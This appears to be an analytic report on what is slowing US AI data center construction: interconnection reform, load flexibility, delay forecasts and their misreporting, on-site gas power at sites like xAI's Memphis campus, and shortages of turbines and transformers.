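The grid operators filed their latest proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC approves the plan and PJM keeps to that schedule, a project that needs a new large transformer would probably wait longer for the transformer than for the study.

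### Connecting sooner by using less at peak times

Grids have to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of their capacity sits unused the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues found that average demand in the regions they studied is about 53% of the peak. They asked how much new demand the country could serve with its existing power plants if the new customers cut back during the busiest hours.

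The study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions, which account for 95% of US peak demand. For each region, it treated the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the system could serve. It then added a constant new load and cut it back whenever total demand exceeded that limit. Suppose a region's limit is 100 GW and new data centers want 10 GW. In an hour when everyone else uses 93 GW, the data centers can use only 7 GW.

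Norris and colleagues increased the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of its maximum annual electricity use.

| Share of annual use cut | New load (GW) | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

These amounts are large compared with the 86 GW of growth that Wood Mackenzie expects by 2030. The cuts are mostly partial. At the 0.5% level, a 1 GW campus would give up about 44 gigawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a full shutdown of less than two days. Spread over 177 hours, the average cut is about 250 MW. A developer who could connect a year earlier on those terms would gain far more computing than it lost.

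But the study doesn't model the transmission network, and it says its results are not an accurate estimate of how much load can connect. A region may have spare power plants while the lines near a site are full. However, the study also ignores the reserves that grid operators keep above the highest past demand, so it may underestimate how much generation is available.

Flexibility also reduces the need for turbines more than the need for transformers. A 1 GW campus that cuts back for 177 hours a year still draws full power the rest of the time, so its own substation has to be big enough to supply 1 GW.

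Many people doubt that AI companies will accept any interruptions. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that data centers have rarely joined programs that pay customers to cut demand. Operators promise their clients constant service and face penalties if they fail, while the payments for cutting demand have usually been small. They can pause the training of an AI model for two hours, but not the work of answering users' questions, which by one estimate uses 60% of a model's electricity.

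Operators can keep computing when their grid power is cut if they have generators or batteries on site. But Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told T&D World that interruptible service creates risks over diesel supply and how long generators can run, which could make developers hesitate.

Evidence since the Duke study is encouraging but limited. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the quality of service acceptable. The cut was close to the study's average, but the trial was tiny. Google also signed agreements with two US utilities that year to reduce AI work when electricity demand is high. Companies seem willing to cut power use for some of their computing, but it is unclear whether they would do so for whole campuses.

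### How much faster procedures could add

RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates how much power the country could gain by 2030 by removing such obstacles. RAND narrowed an initial list of 66 barriers to 17 that the federal government could plausibly help address in time. Better interconnection procedures offer the largest gain, at 65 to 130 GW, partly by letting new plants use spare capacity in existing plants' grid connections without going through the full queue. Faster permits could add 16 to 54 GW, and greater use of backup and on-site generators 11 to 106 GW. Getting more out of existing transmission lines would add up to about 7 GW.

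RAND gets its total of 92 to 297 GW by adding these ranges. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that the barriers depend on each other, since a plant that gets its permit sooner gains little if it then waits years for a connection. RAND could be counting some gigawatts more than once.

The four categories also leave out factory capacity. A new gas plant that gets its interconnection agreement two years early still needs a turbine, and GE Vernova is taking reservations for 2031.

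## Late projects and on-site power

Developers who can't get a turbine or a grid connection in time either open late or make their own electricity. The best-known figure for late data centers comes from a forecast, but news outlets have often reported it as a count.

### What Sightline forecast

In a February study, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open worldwide in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Sightline expected 30–50% of the 16 GW to be late. Latitude Media (2026) reports that Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, so the forecast doesn't measure the effect of equipment shortages alone.

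Latitude Media reports that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but Sightline's own announcement says that 26% of the expected capacity was late and that another 10% of projects pushed back their opening dates. The share of projects and the share of capacity could be quite different, because one gigawatt campus has more capacity than a dozen small ones.

Even at the pessimistic end of the forecast, with half of the 16 GW due in 2026 running late, 8 GW would open that year. That is about a third more than in 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

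The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Sightline's own figures. Large data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build, and 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February. Almost none of that should open in 2026, which would make about 69% of the capacity late. Sightline may have suspected that its data missed some construction.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say Sightline missed a lot of construction. Their satellite images show that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. They also argue that Sightline took unrealistic announcements at face value. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site.

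The three write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing data center tracker, so they have a reason to criticize Sightline's. But over six months, their own estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build and lease out.

### How the forecast turned into a fact

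Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) states in its headline that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize," which is the top of the 30–50% range given in its text. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's US figures in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Sightline counted about 12 GW due in 2026, with about a third of it under construction.

Within days, Tom's Hardware published *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026). Its headline presented a worldwide forecast as a fact about the United States and blamed shortages of power equipment and parts from China, leaving out local opposition. The article itself said only that close to half of the projects were "projected" to be delayed or canceled. The claim was still circulating in October, when KIRO 7 ran *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026), a story supplied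 by a rigging company.

Sightline had counted only nine cancellations by February, but the true number may be higher. Sightline analyst Olivia Wang told Hiar (2026, *Data center construction delays grow*) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project will not be built.

A July report, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), probably covers the February study again rather than an update to it. It describes an outlook from a firm called Currence, with the same 777 projects, 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. After five months of building, a new count would be unlikely to match the old one on every figure.

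Totals for 2026 are still forecasts. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect 21 GW of new data centers in the United States, almost twice what Sightline estimated developers had scheduled. Goldman Sachs is more pessimistic about the longer run, predicting that only 50–60% of planned capacity will open in the next two years, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. The obstacles Martucci lists include shortages of equipment and labor, and public opposition over water, power bills and quality of life.

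### What holds projects up

Individual sites give a better idea of the causes. DataOne, which is building a campus in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. Installing and testing the equipment added four or five more, by Knuhtsen and colleagues' estimate, so late deliveries caused roughly a third of the delay. (Ten or eleven months is still very fast for a data center.)

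The developer Core Scientific blamed the delay at Denton, Texas, on permits, bad weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer lengthened the delay.

Equipment shortages matter more when the utility has to supply the equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say utilities have promised developers power in 2027 (500 MW for one site, for example) and later changed the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers weren't available sooner. They don't name the sites. They also cite figures for power plants in PJM, where permitting caused 29% of schedule changes between January 2023 and January 2026 and supply-chain problems caused 23%.

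Local opposition is also a growing cause. It blocked or delayed 45 US projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opponents mostly stop speculative proposals that have no equipment on order. If so, the lost capacity was unlikely to open soon anyway.

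### Building a power plant next door

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the grid can burn natural gas on site. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial gas turbines are similar in size but simpler, and piston engines work much like a car's but are far larger. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel compared these three options in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (December 2025).

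| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt, installed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

Crews can install the small turbines in a few weeks, while the larger engines can take up to ten months. Heavy-duty turbines take a long time to arrive, and building the plant then takes another 24 to 30 months.

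Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cost more, at $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, and their stacks last only five or six years. But they take just weeks to install, and they emit very little smog-forming pollution, which makes permits easier to get.

Buyers often take whatever generating equipment is available. One of Meta's on-site plants in Ohio combines three kinds of turbine with 15 piston engines, which probably makes it awkward to maintain.

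A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data center that uses 200 MW. With 11 MW engines, it would install 26 of them, or 286 MW, so that it could keep running with one broken down and others in maintenance. With 30 MW turbines, it would install nine, or 270 MW. The spares add 35–43% to the size of the plant. At the prices in the table, the engines would cost about $490–570 million, including $150–170 million for spare capacity.

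Large turbines make it harder to provide backup power. A 1 GW campus that ran on 400 MW turbines would need three to meet its demand and a fourth in case one failed. Those four would total 1,600 MW and still not include a spare to cover for a turbine under maintenance.

Companies can save money by accepting more interruptions. The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves around six hours a year without it. Meta aims for 99% at many of its new AI data centers, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues that speed and scale now matter far more to AI companies than perfect reliability.

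Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, pipeline or air permit, but it is difficult to run a data center on them alone. A 1 GW campus would need about 14 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a 14-hour night, while a typical battery plant of that power holds two to four. Short circuits are another problem. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, explain that a turbine or engine sends five to ten times its normal current into a fault, which trips the circuit breaker. The electronics on solar panels and batteries limit the surge to about twice the normal current at most, so an ordinary breaker may not trip. Google is building very large solar and battery projects, but keeps those sites connected to the grid.

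### Turbines in Memphis

The best-known example of bridging power is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's xAI opened its Colossus 1 data center in 2024. The site could at first draw only 8 MW from the grid, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Renting the turbines avoided the wait for new ones, and xAI also added truck-mounted engines. It planned to switch to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines, and to keep the generators for emergencies.

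Running the chips on turbines was harder than xAI expected. The computers' power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and swings like that can wear out a turbine's shaft. Holbrook and colleagues say the company added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth out the swings.

xAI also moved quickly on its next data center, Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse in March 2025, and by late August SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers on the site, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to get that far.

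The power plant for Colossus 2 is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the rules were more favorable. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court because turbines of this size fall under a federal emission standard. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

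The dispute is partly about nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A gas plant of this type normally goes through a full federal review if it could emit more than 250 tons of them a year, and the review can add years to a project. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls would reach that threshold at about 259 MW. At the same emission rate, a 1.2 GW plant running constantly would emit more than 1,100 tons a year.

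### A slower start in New Mexico

Oracle tried to stay under the limit at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. It split the power supply into two gas plants and asked the state to cap each one's emissions just below 250 tons. One plant's equipment could emit 521 tons. State officials said they couldn't enforce caps so close to the limit, and the plans drew about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which should emit about 37 tons a year.

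The fuel cells didn't solve the project's permit and pipeline problems. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit process, and in September it refused to let the process resume. The campus also needs a new gas pipeline, which missed its August 2026 deadline and still had no approved route. In June, SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029. By September it expected gas to arrive in April or May 2027 and the plant to reach full power in mid-2028. Nobody outside the project can know very precisely when it will open if a specialist firm's estimate changes that much in three months.

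Permits and the pipeline have delayed Jupiter more than a shortage of generators has. Still, one of the original applications left the choice of turbine open, "depending on availability for purchase."

### Orders far ahead of operating plants

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding orders for generators to power AI data centers on site, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter alone. Only about 3 GW of US data center capacity will run on such power by the end of the year. (They also say at one point that the 3 GW is already running.)

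The 75 GW of generators would power much less than 75 GW of computing equipment. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, because the plant also has to run the cooling and cover breakdowns. At that ratio, the 75 GW could power about 46 GW of computing equipment. Some buyers have also ordered turbines without a data center to power, hoping to find a site or sell their place in the queue.

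Texas has four times as much planned data center capacity with on-site generation as any other state, according to Wood Mackenzie findings reported by the American Public Power Association (2026). Sightline found that sites relying wholly or partly on their own power made up less than 10% of projects but nearly half of announced capacity, mostly because of a few very large campuses. Among projects due in 2026, only 3% planned to use on-site power alone.

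On-site power may quickly become more common. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028, because they think the grid will have no spare generating capacity by 2027.

### Can money overcome the shortage?

In 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he had chips he couldn't plug in because he was short of powered buildings to put them in. That suggests power, rather than chips, limited at least one very large buyer at the time. But he didn't say how many chips were idle, and a powered building can be late for reasons other than its transformers.

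Works in Progress also calls electricity the main bottleneck, but says the country has enough power and connects new sites too slowly. It proposes auctioning places in a fast-track queue for power plants instead of relying on first come, first served. The most valuable projects would go first, and the whole queue could move faster if the cost deterred speculative applications that waste engineers' time.

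Other researchers think AI companies can get around the shortages by spending more. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article by Anson Ho and three colleagues on why power is "less of a bottleneck than you think." SemiAnalysis argues the point in detail, on the grounds that electricity costs little compared with everything else in an AI data center.

Suppose a campus draws 1 GW all year and pays $60 per megawatt-hour, an assumed price. Its electricity costs

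1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $526 million a year.

If on-site power costs twice as much, the company pays another $526 million a year. Suppose the whole campus, including its chips, costs $10 billion a year, a round number close to the $10–12 billion a year that Pandey and colleagues say an AI cloud company can earn from each gigawatt. One idle month then wastes about $830 million, so paying double for a year of electricity adds less cost than three weeks of delay.

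The company loses less if it can delay buying the chips or send them to another site that has power. But if it already has chips sitting idle for lack of power, almost any source of electricity is worth paying for.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. They say a company selling access to its own AI models can bring in $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt, so about 20 days of revenue would cover the plant. For companies that rent out computing, Pandey and colleagues' lower revenue figure implies five or six months. The plant looks affordable in both cases, although these estimates use revenue rather than profit.

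Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 GW of on-site power in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron.

### Buying a place in line

A strategy that makes sense for one company may not work for the whole industry. If factories can make only so many turbines, a buyer who pays extra just takes one from someone else. Some of the spending clearly works this way. Slot reservations for on-site generators commonly cost 10–15% up front, which shuts out companies with less cash. One buyer got a turbine years sooner by taking over another's slot for 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included. The deal did not increase the number of turbines the factory made.

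On-site plants need transformers and switchgear too, and Holbrook and colleagues think the bottleneck is shifting from generators to this equipment. CBRE agrees in its *Midyear Outlook* that on-site power can shorten the wait but warns that backlogs of electrical equipment remain a risk.

Gas can be just as hard to get. A new 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, for power plants that will supply a Meta campus through the grid, will take 19 months from federal application to opening. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus applied for permission to run 5,230 MW of generators but had contracted for enough gas for about 750 MW.

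Workers are also scarce, and SemiAnalysis estimates that data center construction will be short of 288,000 in 2027. Installing piston engines takes many electricians, so a developer who chooses them may have fewer available to build the data center itself.

One counterargument is that high prices also attract new suppliers. Holbrook and colleagues counted 12 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data center power in 2025, and 22 a year later. The engine maker INNIO plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar is raising production of large engines to nearly three times its 2024 level. ProEnergy turns old Boeing 747 engines into power turbines.

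Piston engines add to the supply of generating equipment because they need far less of the heat-resistant alloy that limits turbine production, and some come from factories that used to serve mainly ships or backup power. Other plans are less certain. For example, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, has sold 1.2 GW of turbines to the data center developer Crusoe, but was still testing the engine in December 2025.

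High prices have so far done less to increase the supply of transformers. A factory that Hitachi Energy announced in Virginia in September 2025 won't open until 2028, and suppliers quote waits of three to five years for one small part of the device that adjusts a large transformer's voltage. American buyers have turned to China instead. Imports of high-power Chinese transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Tom's Hardware. These imports add to US supply, but new tariffs or a worsening trade dispute could cut them off.
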